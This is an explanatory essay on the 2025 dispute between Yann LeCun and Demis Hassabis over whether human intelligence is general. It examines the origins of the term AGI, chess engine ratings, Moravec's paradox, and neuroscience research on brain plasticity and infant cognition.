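# Does general intelligence exist? The dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis

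## What LeCun, Hassabis and Musk said

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of things the human mind can do. Several leading AI companies name it as their goal, but researchers have never agreed on which tasks count, or on whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field. Most definitions assume that human intelligence is itself general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, whose research helped to found modern AI, rejected that assumption. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is specialized for a limited set of tasks that people evolved to do and is poor at most others. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a far more demanding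 idea. Elon Musk, who owned X, wrote that Hassabis was right.

If LeCun is right, some of the most valuable companies in the world call their goal "artificial general intelligence" because of a mistaken belief that human intelligence is general. The goal could still be achievable, and LeCun himself wants to build machines that exceed human ability.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology. He used it for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The paper received almost no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've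 achieved AGI.'*, a history of the term and the quarrels over it.

A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud. Legg was working with Ben Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and other computer scientists on a book about machine learning systems that could take on a wide range of problems. The learning programs then in fashion could each do only the task they were trained for, and the group wanted a name for systems with broader abilities. Goertzel had thought of "real AI" and "strong AI". Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and this time the name caught on.

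So Legg and Goertzel used "general" as the opposite of "narrow". A system would count as general if it could handle many kinds of problem where its predecessors handled one, which is a much lower bar than handling every possible problem. Goertzel's definition in the book fits this reading. It requires a system to understand and control itself reasonably well, handle many sorts of complex problem in different settings, and learn to handle problems it knew nothing about when it was built.

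Gubrud had measured machines against the human brain, and Legg later defined AGI more loosely, as a machine capable of "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn points out that this definition doesn't specify which things or which people. It also makes "general" mean roughly "as capable as a human", which is the usage LeCun objects to.

### The three men

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and nearly all of today's AI depends on it. In LeCun and Manyika, a published conversation, the Google executive James Manyika introduces LeCun as one of the godfathers of the modern era of AI. At the time of his exchange with Hassabis, LeCun was leaving Meta after twelve years, where he had been chief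 AI scientist, and was raising money for a startup. He now chairs that company, AMI Labs, and remains a professor at New York University. AMI works on world models, which are learned internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's reasons for the move and his view that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are a dead end.

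Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of its first business plan, making DeepMind the first company with AGI as a commercial goal. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In December 2025 he was still running DeepMind, by then part of Google. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

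Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, owned both X, where the exchange took place, and xAI, a competitor of DeepMind. In June 2026, LeCun called xAI a "failure" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

All three men had a stake in the dispute. LeCun was looking for investors in an alternative to language models, Hassabis had spent fifteen years building a laboratory around the idea of AGI, and Musk owned a rival laboratory. These interests may help explain the tone of their remarks, but they don't affect whether the arguments are sound.

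### The podcast

LeCun had objected to the term before the exchange. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his remarks at a conference in Paris in February 2025, where he said his team at Meta disliked the name AGI, a misnomer in his view because human intelligence is "quite specialized". The team used the term Advanced Machine Intelligence instead and pronounced its abbreviation, AMI, like the French word for friend. LeCun's company now has that name.

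LeCun made the point again, less politely, in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025. He said that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. In his view, people handle the physical world well enough and other people very well, but "we suck" at chess because the human brain lacks the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves and replies as a computer does. Other animals also outdo people at many tasks.

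LeCun called people's apparent versatility an illusion. He argued that people can think only of problems they can grasp, so they seem general to themselves and never notice the many problems they can't imagine. He mentioned mathematical arguments for this without giving them at that point, and concluded that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS".

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes several remarks from the episode that go beyond the word "general". LeCun described intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. He called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", because he thinks the real world is too complicated for a system that breaks everything into tokens, the small units of text or other data that a language model processes. He also disagreed with people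 who fear that a superintelligent AI would seize power, arguing that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are separate things.

On 16 December a clip of the remarks about general intelligence spread on X. Most people who then argued about LeCun's position had seen the clip but not the rest of the conversation.

On 20 December, before Hassabis had written anything on the subject, Sullivan (2025) noted in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* that many people in AI and neuroscience disagree with LeCun. They say that a creature can be a generalist without being the best at every task or able to imagine every task, especially compared with a machine, such as a calculator, that does one thing very well. Sullivan did not take a side. He interpreted LeCun's broader point as practical advice that laboratories should concentrate on specific, useful things AI can do.

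### The posts of 22 December

In a post on Monday 22 December, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He wrote that brains are the most complex phenomena known in the universe so far and that they are "extremely general".

Hassabis then conceded that nobody can get around the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Any practical, finite system must therefore specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it has to learn. But he thought this didn't affect his main point, which was about what a system can learn in principle. He appealed to the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory. Given enough time, memory and data, he wrote, the architecture of a general system can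 learn anything computable, meaning anything that a step-by-step procedure could work out. He added that the human brain and AI foundation models are both "approximate Turing Machines". A foundation model, such as a large language model, is one that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks.

LeCun had used chess to show how limited people are. Hassabis ended by saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He wrote that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the strongest human player in history, may not play optimally, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis found it incredible what Carlsen and everyone else can do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

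LeCun replied the same day, in a milder tone than on the podcast. He thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. "I object to the use of 'general' to designate 'human level'", he wrote, because humans are extremely specialized. He granted part of Hassabis's point about Turing machines, agreeing that the human brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could run any computer program given unlimited time and memory. But he argued that the brain is so inefficient at most computational problems that this matters little in practice, when time and memory are limited. He also offered one of the mathematical arguments he had alluded to on the podcast, a calculation about the optic nerve meant to show that the brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

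Also on 22 December, Musk shared Hassabis's post and wrote "Demis is right", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported. He gave no argument, so it is hard to tell which of Hassabis's claims he was endorsing. He later disagreed with Hassabis about where AGI stops and superintelligence begins.

The argument then moved from X to a paper by LeCun and three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper restates the objection from December and answers it. It attributes the whole objection, including the point about Turing machines, to both Musk and Hassabis, although Musk's post was only three words long. It replies that LeCun had not confused the two ideas but had denied both that people are universally intelligent and that they are general in the sense Hassabis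 had described.

### Three questions in one

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about three questions at once: what the word "general" should mean, how broad human ability is, and whether machines can equal that ability. A person can answer each question without committing to an answer on the others, and the two men disagree much more on some than on others.

The dispute involved at least two meanings of "general". One is breadth, the ability to do many different kinds of task, as an educated adult can. Another is the ability to learn any learnable task given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis defends the second meaning, and his remarks about Turing machines make little sense under the first. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two similar meanings and complain that both are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it. Universal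 intelligence, which Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence, comes from Legg and Marcus Hutter. It measures how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. No experiment can settle which of these "general" should mean, because that is a matter of choice, and LeCun's remark about vocabulary is fair on this point.

The dispute is not entirely about the word "general". Without it, LeCun would still say that evolution fitted people for a small set of tasks and left them hopeless at most others, and Hassabis would still say that the human brain can learn practically anything. Evidence can count for or against both claims. They are also less directly opposed than they look, because the two men measure human ability against different standards. LeCun compares what people can do with the set of all possible problems, or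 with the best machine at a given task. Hassabis compares it with what one might have expected from a brain shaped by hunting and gathering. Someone could accept that people master a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions and also that their range is astonishing for an animal. The two men would still disagree about whether what people could learn in theory, with unlimited time and memory, is evidence of the abilities they actually have.

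LeCun and Hassabis come closest to agreeing on what machines can achieve, and much of the press coverage got this wrong. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?* presented the exchange as a clash over whether AI can truly match human intelligence, with LeCun as the doubter. Benzinga was more accurate, but it presented a choice between AGI as an achievable goal and AGI as a misleading label, when AGI could be both. LeCun's position is roughly that the label is misleading but people will reach the goal. In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do things that humans can't. Someone who thought machines could never match human ability would not set that goal for the field.

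If anything, the claim that people are specialized weakens such doubts, because a limited set of abilities should be easier to match than an unlimited one.

LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. He had already argued the point with Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher who thought that scaling up simple next-word prediction could produce something people would recognize as understanding. Hassabis held a view close to LeCun's, at least for a time. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, a month after the posts, both men said in separate remarks that the large language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence. It quoted Hassabis's view that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. By August, Hassabis was telling his staff that AGI was close.

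## LeCun's argument that human intelligence is specialized

LeCun's argument is more orderly than the phrase "complete BS" suggests. His talks, together with the paper he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, contain four premises:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean intelligence at the human level.
2. Evolution made people good at what survival in the physical and social world required.
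3. People are poor at most other tasks.
4. People seem general to themselves because they cannot think of the problems they are blind to.

LeCun concludes that human intelligence is specialized, and that "general" is therefore the wrong word for the human level.

Hassabis can hardly dispute the point about usage. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him describing AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". LeCun's argument rests on the claims that evolution fitted people for certain tasks and that they are poor at most others. The blind-spot claim would explain why people don't seem narrow, but even if it is true, LeCun still needs another reason to think that they are poor at most things.

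LeCun also needs a way of counting tasks, because "most" has no clear meaning without one. If every possible rule for turning inputs into outputs counts as a task, people can do almost none of them, and his optic-nerve calculation relies on a count of this kind. People do very well when the count includes only tasks that somebody has wanted done, partly because for most of history only people were available to do them.

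### Earlier versions of the argument

LeCun had already made most of this argument in a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He told Fridman that he disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "nothing like general". Fridman objected that people can learn in many domains and combine what they learn. LeCun answered with the optic-nerve calculation and then the blind-spot argument.

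In a May 2022 Facebook post, LeCun listed "a few obvious facts" about AI, starting with the claim that there is no such thing as AGI because "even humans are specialized" (Choe, 2022, *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*). He made the same point in April 2024 (The Next Web, 2024, *Meta’s AI chief*). That October, he told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term "AGI". His reason was that people are "highly specialized", and every problem they can imagine is, trivially, one that they can imagine (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

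LeCun had held this view since at least 2019, six years before Hassabis replied to it. He was working for Facebook then and had no startup to promote, so he didn't invent the argument to suit whatever interests he may have had in December 2025.

He was already optimistic about machines. In a slide discussed in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, he denied that AGI exists and predicted that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". The post points out that most people would call that AGI.

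### What people evolved to do

Goldfeder and colleagues support the claim about evolution by arguing that a change that suits an organism better to one way of life often makes it worse at another, so natural selection tends to favor specialists. This is generally true, but selection for a particular purpose can produce an ability with many other uses. For example, the ability to plan a hunt can also be used to plan other things, and LeCun himself suggested to Fridman that human reasoning may have grown out of the planning that earlier species needed to hunt and to survive the winter.

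LeCun's favorite example of human learning is harder to reconcile with his argument that human intelligence is specialized. He often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, usually without crashing, yet humans did not evolve to drive. LeCun told Fridman that learners rely on a model of the physical world that they have been building since infancy. Babies discover at around eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall, so a learner driver already knows that driving off a cliff is a bad idea. He also compared people with the best general-purpose learning programs of 2019, which needed about 80 hours to reach a level on Atari games that a person reaches in 15 minutes.

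The explanation is plausible, but it broadens the premise considerably. If driving counts as something people evolved to do because it draws on an evolved grasp of physics, then so do flying an aircraft, performing surgery and much of engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". That claim needs a criterion, fixed in advance, for which tasks fall within the range. Otherwise the range can be redrawn to include whatever people learn well and exclude whatever they learn badly, and no observation could count against the claim.

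### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The pattern that tasks easy for people are often hard for computers, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a far shorter time. The older skills therefore feel effortless, and people underestimate how much computation they take.

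LeCun cites the paradox often, including in the March 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. The Decoder reported that he said on the podcast that started the dispute that computers had mastered calculus and other supposedly intellectual work decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the paradox "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality". It is good evidence for two weaker claims, that people have powerful inherited equipment for seeing and moving, and that how hard they find a task is a poor guide to its difficulty in any wider sense. But it provides little evidence about whether people are bad at the tasks they find hard. Millions of people learn calculus, which no cat does, even though they find it harder than walking.

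The paradox also compares people with the computers that engineers could build at the time. For decades, recognizing a cat in a photograph was a standard example of something that a toddler could do and a computer couldn't. Deep learning, which LeCun did as much as almost anyone to develop, then made the task routine for computers without changing how specialized people were.

The usual examples are also somewhat cherry-picked. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting the weather on a particular day two months ahead is hard for both. A few striking contrasts, such as chess and walking, can't show how often a task is easy for one and hard for the other.

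### Why computers are better at chess

LeCun's main example of human weakness is chess, which people have for centuries taken as a mark of intellect. He said people lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves, which grows quickly. A player in the middle of a game has about 30 legal moves, and each allows about 30 replies. Two moves by each side therefore give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, possible sequences, and three moves by each side give about 729 million. A person can consider only a tiny share of these. The developers of Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess programs, report that version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that rate it could search all 729 million in about a second and a half.

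LeCun said people lack the memory for "breadth-first" exploration, which means examining every move at one depth before looking a move deeper. This detail is slightly off, because chess programs like Stockfish mostly follow one line of play down, back up, and skip branches that can't affect the choice of move. This needs much less memory than a breadth-first search, so speed probably accounts for most of the machine's advantage. People lack that speed too, so his point still holds.

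A program can also play very well without searching when it chooses a move. In Google DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI chess’ directory*), a neural network evaluates positions directly, somewhat as a strong player does at a glance. However, the network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a program that does search, so its skill depends largely on searches done beforehand.

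### How far ahead the machines are

Chess players and chess programs both have Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

Magnus Carlsen had a rating of 2840 in the month of the exchange, according to Chess.com's *Martinez Surges In December 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). A year later he is still first in the world, but ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives his rating as 2804, his lowest since November 2010. For Stockfish 18, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported a rating of 3612 from 2,800 games on a single processor. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the same version between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the programs have. The formula then gives these scores:

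| Weaker side | Stronger side | Rating gap | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen (2804) | Stockfish 18, lowest figure (3553) | 749 | 1.3 |
| Carlsen (2804) | Stockfish 18, Schüle's figure (3612) | 808 | 0.9 |
| Carlsen (2804) | Stockfish 18, highest figure (3665) | 861 | 0.7 |
| Strong club player (2000) | Carlsen (2804) | 804 | 1.0 |

Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish, perhaps from two draws. A strong club player could expect about the same against Carlsen. The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is still growing. The Stockfish team measured version 19 at up to 44 Elo points above version 18.

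These ratings can only be compared roughly, because Carlsen's comes from games against people, Stockfish's comes from games against other programs, and very few serious games connect the two scales. A rating also depends on the list it comes from. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points for one variant of chess with unusual starting positions and 3829 for another.

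The formula works well within a single list. One program in Banks's tables scored 9.3 percent against opponents averaging 392 points stronger, and the formula gives 9.5 percent. This agreement is expected because Banks's group calculates the ratings from the results. Still, no reasonable adjustment between the scales would make the match close. Stockfish's developers say that it beats any human even on old or cheap hardware.

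### Good at chess compared with what?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively. They add that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

The best machine is an odd objective standard because it changes with every release. Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 9, from February 2018, at 3083 in games with short time limits, which is 470 points below version 18. Stockfish 9 would be expected to score about six points in a hundred games against version 18. If Carlsen is bad at chess because he is much weaker than the best machine, then Stockfish 9 is bad at chess too, although it has been far stronger than any person since its release.

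Perfect play would be a fixed standard, but nobody knows what it is except in positions with only a few pieces left, which computers have analyzed completely. Chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, and a machine that examined 500 million a second would need more than 10^27 years to examine them all. Carlsen surely falls well short of perfection, as Hassabis conceded, but Stockfish may too, since each version has so far beaten the one before.

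We usually judge how good someone is at something by comparing them with other people. When someone says that Carlsen is good at chess, they mean that he beats nearly everyone he plays. LeCun is right that this doesn't show how good humans are at chess as a species, because Carlsen could beat nearly everyone even if all humans played badly.

Carlsen does better against Stockfish when the comparison is how fast each learned. Stockfish's developers trained version 19's neural network on hundreds of billions of positions. A person who looked at one position every second, without sleeping, would need over 3,000 years to see a hundred billion. Carlsen became world champion at 22. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want to measure intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks, and by that measure the phrase "objectively bad at chess" looks hard to defend.

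LeCun's chess example is poor evidence that people are specialized. It proves that machines can far exceed people at a task that people once thought required great intelligence, and Stockfish is the right comparison for that claim. But people who lose to Stockfish can still do thousands of other tasks, while Stockfish can only play chess. To show that people are narrow, LeCun needs many tasks that people can't do even passably. Chess isn't one of them, because an ordinary person can learn to play a passable game in a few weeks.

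### Inventing chess and building the engine

In his reply, Hassabis shifted the discussion from how well people play chess to the fact that they invented it, along with science and the 747. These inventions are relevant to how broad human intelligence is, because hunter-gatherers never had to design a board game or a jet airliner. If people could adapt only to the problems their ancestors faced, it is hard to see how they could have invented either.

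Chess is the weaker of Hassabis's two examples. People designed it for other people, and a game with 32 pieces that lasts an afternoon suits human memory and patience, so inventing it doesn't show any ability outside the human range. The 747 is better evidence because it has to obey the laws of aerodynamics, which nobody chose to suit human minds. But both were the work of many people. Chess developed over more than a thousand years from an Indian ancestor, and Boeing needed thousands of employees to produce the 747. These examples show what people can do together, with writing and schools to pass on what they learn, which isn't enough to support Hassabis's claim about individual brains.

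Humans also invented the programs that beat Carlsen, but building one doesn't solve chess in the mathematical sense. That would require proving what happens from the starting position if both sides play perfectly, and no engine does that. In a looser sense, the builder has solved the problem of finding excellent moves, but can't play them without the machine. The builder also didn't work out everything the engine relies on, because the neural network in a modern engine learns to evaluate positions through training.

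Hassabis has reason to count tools as part of human ability. Google DeepMind traces his path to AGI to 1988, when an Amiga 500 home computer and a game of Othello led him to the idea that software could act on people's behalf. Choe similarly complained that LeCun's 2022 post left out people's ability to change their surroundings by making tools, farming and building. Goldfeder and colleagues use the ease of writing a strong chess program to discount Carlsen's skill, but if tools count, that ease is evidence of how much people can do.

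But we can't always count a tool's abilities as human abilities. If people built an AI that outdid them at everything, and its abilities counted as theirs, they would by definition be able to do everything it could, and comparing people with machines would be pointless. It makes more sense to credit Stockfish with playing chess and its developers with seeing how to turn a game into a calculation. The developers' skill is different and more general, because the same kind of search also works on other games and on planning problems.

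### Testing the blind-spot premise

The version of the blind-spot premise that LeCun gave at Columbia is true by definition, since the problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine. It does mean that people can't prove their own generality by listing problems and noticing that they can think about every one. But it doesn't show that people are wrong to feel general, because they would feel that way whether or not they were.

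He also gave Fridman the example of a gas in a container. A physicist can describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and write equations relating them. A full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule, which is far more information. Entropy measures the missing information, and people call the energy of the untracked motion heat. LeCun said the molecules might be moving in some strongly structured way that people are "just not wired to perceive".

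This example partly works against him. Being unable to sense something is a real limitation, but it doesn't stop people from thinking about it. Nobody can feel a single molecule of air, yet physicists worked out that gases consist of molecules and found a way to calculate how much information about them is missing. People can't see X-rays or hear most of the sounds that bats make, but they discovered both with instruments. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something that animals do well and people can't. But people discovered how bats do it, and they build sonar. Some blind people also learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than a bat.

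People can also state problems that they can't solve, such as how to play perfect chess. Turing even proved in 1936 that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. LeCun does something similar when he counts the functions that he says the brain can't represent. He could fairly answer that counting a collection is different from understanding its members, much as a person can know how many books a library holds without having read them.

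There may still be things that people can't conceive of at all. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that there are, comparing people to a rat in a maze where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. The rat can't learn the maze, and it has no idea which concept it lacks. People could be in the same position about something else. Unlike the rat, though, people can acquire concepts their ancestors lacked. Nobody in 1600 could have asked a sensible question about quantum entanglement, but undergraduates with the same kind of brain now study it. Many blind spots, then, come from missing ideas and instruments, and people have removed a good number of them. LeCun's argument requires others that no teaching or instrument could ever remove. He can't give an example, because people can think about any problem he could describe.

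## What psychology and neuroscience show about how general people are

LeCun's evidence that people are specialized comes mostly from comparing them with machines and other animals. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the human mind more directly, and they have long disagreed about whether it is a general learner or a collection of abilities that each evolved for a particular job. It could be both, since a child could be born with specialized abilities and still use them to learn many things that no ancestor learned.

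### Sight in the auditory cortex

Some striking evidence for a general learner comes from ferrets. Signals from the eyes normally pass through a relay deep in the brain to the visual cortex, part of the brain's outer layer, while signals from the ears pass through a different relay to the auditory cortex. Mriganka Sur and colleagues cut off the auditory relay from its usual input in newborn ferrets. Fibers from the eyes then grew into it, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual signals. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, a similar operation in newborn hamsters can redirect fibers from the eyes to the relay for touch.

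*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. The rewired auditory cortex had such cells too, and they were just as sharply tuned. But the patches formed a cruder map, with only 1.1 points per square millimeter where patches for all the angles meet, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The new input had changed the auditory cortex a great deal but had not turned it into visual cortex.

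The ferrets could also use the visual signals that reached their rewired auditory cortex. Sur's laboratory rewired one side of the brain, trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed them lights that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though less finely than with a normal visual pathway. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), a critical review of such experiments, recounts that the animals lost most of their ability to detect these lights after Sur's team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

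The obvious explanation is that different areas of cortex process signals in much the same way, whichever sense supplies them. This gives Hassabis only limited support, because the animals were ferrets, which are not general learners. Flexible cortex is therefore not enough to make an animal a general learner.

### Seeing through the skin

In the late 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues tried something comparable with people, without surgery. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes the apparatus, a dental chair with 400 small vibrators in its back, in a 20-by-20 square. A television camera controlled them, and each one vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. The team tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people.

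Users first had to name a circle, a square or a triangle. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting them, their answers were still close to chance after 60 attempts. When they could move the camera and the researchers corrected their mistakes, they got everything right by the third set of 18 attempts. Seven people blind from birth, who each used the device for more than 40 hours in total, also practiced at length on about 25 objects, including a telephone and a coffee cup. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by the fifth time they often needed less than 10 seconds. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image on their backs. While moving the camera, users described objects in front of them rather than sensations on their skin.

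Experienced blind users did worse with the device than sighted people did with their eyes. Asked which of four ways a checkerboard was tilted, they were right 83 percent of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average. Sighted people who looked at the same 400-point picture on a screen were right 97 percent of the time and took 2.8 seconds. The coarseness of the picture, which White and colleagues blamed for the device's limits, can't explain the whole gap, because both groups had the same picture. Blind users had to turn two wheels to move the camera, which probably accounts for much of the extra time.

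In both the ferret and dental chair experiments, a familiar kind of information arrived through an unfamiliar channel. Finding objects in space is one of the oldest tasks animals face. LeCun could count it among the things people evolved to do, so evidence against him has to come from a task they did not evolve to do.

### Learning to read

People invented reading only about 5,000 years ago. Ventura (2014) points out in *Let's face it* that this is too recent for a brain system for recognizing written words to have evolved. Yet literate adults have a small region on the underside of the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words, and it is in much the same place whether they read French or Chinese.

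Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, watched this region appear by scanning ten six-year-olds six times, from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school. Eight of the children returned for another scan a year later. At the start, none could read more than seven words a minute, but by the end of the first school year they averaged 33. Within the first few months of school, a patch of cortex that had responded weakly to pictures of tools began to respond more strongly to words, while keeping its response to tools. Ten children is a small sample, but following the same children avoids the usual problem that readers and non-readers differ in other ways.

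Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, ran a randomized trial in which five-year-olds spent 30 hours over two weeks learning either letters or spoken-language skills. The teaching made the two groups' visual responses diverge, but not quite as expected, because most of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group. The increase in the letters group was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no sign that responses to words grew at the expense of responses to faces or objects.

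Reading is a serious problem for the claim that people are good only at what they evolved to do, because hundreds of millions of people read fluently without any evolved system for it. But reading depends on abilities that did evolve. The word region probably forms where it does because that part of the brain already has good connections to language areas and handles fine detail at the center of vision. People also designed writing to suit human eyes, unlike barcodes, which can carry text but which hardly anyone learns to read.

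### How far the cortex can be repurposed

Makin and Krakauer argue that a spare piece of cortex can't take over just any job, even early in life, though popular accounts of the brain often suggest otherwise. They say that a region counts as reorganized only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and thereby usefully changes behavior. In their view the rewired ferrets don't meet this standard, because detecting a light may need only a basic operation that auditory cortex already performs on sounds. Telling stripes apart takes more than detecting a light, but it still doesn't show that the ferrets used the cells' new sensitivity to angles.

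They are similarly skeptical that other functions take over the visual cortex of blind people, even though it responds to touch and sound. Most of these responses occur in areas that seem to handle several senses in sighted people too, and the areas tend to keep their usual functions. For example, a region that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds to the feel of them in blind people. Surgeons have also removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could see something immediately, and some common visual illusions fooled them. That would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

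Makin also took part in a study that scanned the brains of three adults before they had an arm amputated and for up to five years afterward (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025, *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*). The brain's territory for the lips did not spread into the territory for the missing hand, although older research had suggested it would. A computer program trained on scans from before the amputation could still identify which phantom finger a person was trying to move, with an accuracy of 67 to 90 percent in the final scans. The sample was small, and the result may hold only for adults, because other researchers have found changes in the brains of children who lost a limb.

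Other neuroscientists think the skeptics have gone too far. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, point out that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to spoken sentences, and more strongly when the grammar is more complex. People with stronger responses do better on grammar tasks. Other parts respond to mental arithmetic, and more strongly when the sums are harder. Grammar and arithmetic are hard to describe as the visual cortex's original function applied to a new input. Xiao and colleagues accept that Makin and Krakauer's tests are reasonable, and they don't claim that anyone has conclusively demonstrated an entirely new computation, but they doubt that stronger versions of existing inputs can explain everything.

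A study with some of the same authors suggests that the normal pattern partly results from seeing. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared brain scans of 475 infants about two weeks old, 30 blind adults and 50 blindfolded sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in reasoning and planning, than with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults had the same pattern, and sighted adults had the reverse. This is evidence against the idea that every brain starts out organized like a sighted adult's. It doesn't show that an infant's visual cortex could process grammar, because areas whose activity rises and falls together needn't be doing the same work.

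Even if Makin and Krakauer were right about all of this, it wouldn't prove LeCun right. A brain made of parts with fixed jobs could still be general if it could combine those parts in enough ways. An ordinary computer can run many kinds of program even though its parts have fixed jobs.

### What infants know, and how the brain handles faces

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has spent decades studying what children know before anyone could have taught them much. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents and their goals, social beings, number, and geometry. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) had listed four and possibly a fifth. Spelke (2000) described such systems as limited because each represents only a small subset of the things infants encounter.

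In one experiment, newborns heard a series of syllables while looking at pictures of objects. When the choice was between 4 and 12, they looked longer at the picture whose number of objects matched the number of syllables. They couldn't tell 4 from 8, although six-month-olds can distinguish numbers that differ by a factor of two. Infants' knowledge of objects also has odd gaps. Ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe take turns appearing from behind a screen. When the researchers lifted the screen and only one object was there, the infants showed no surprise, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different.

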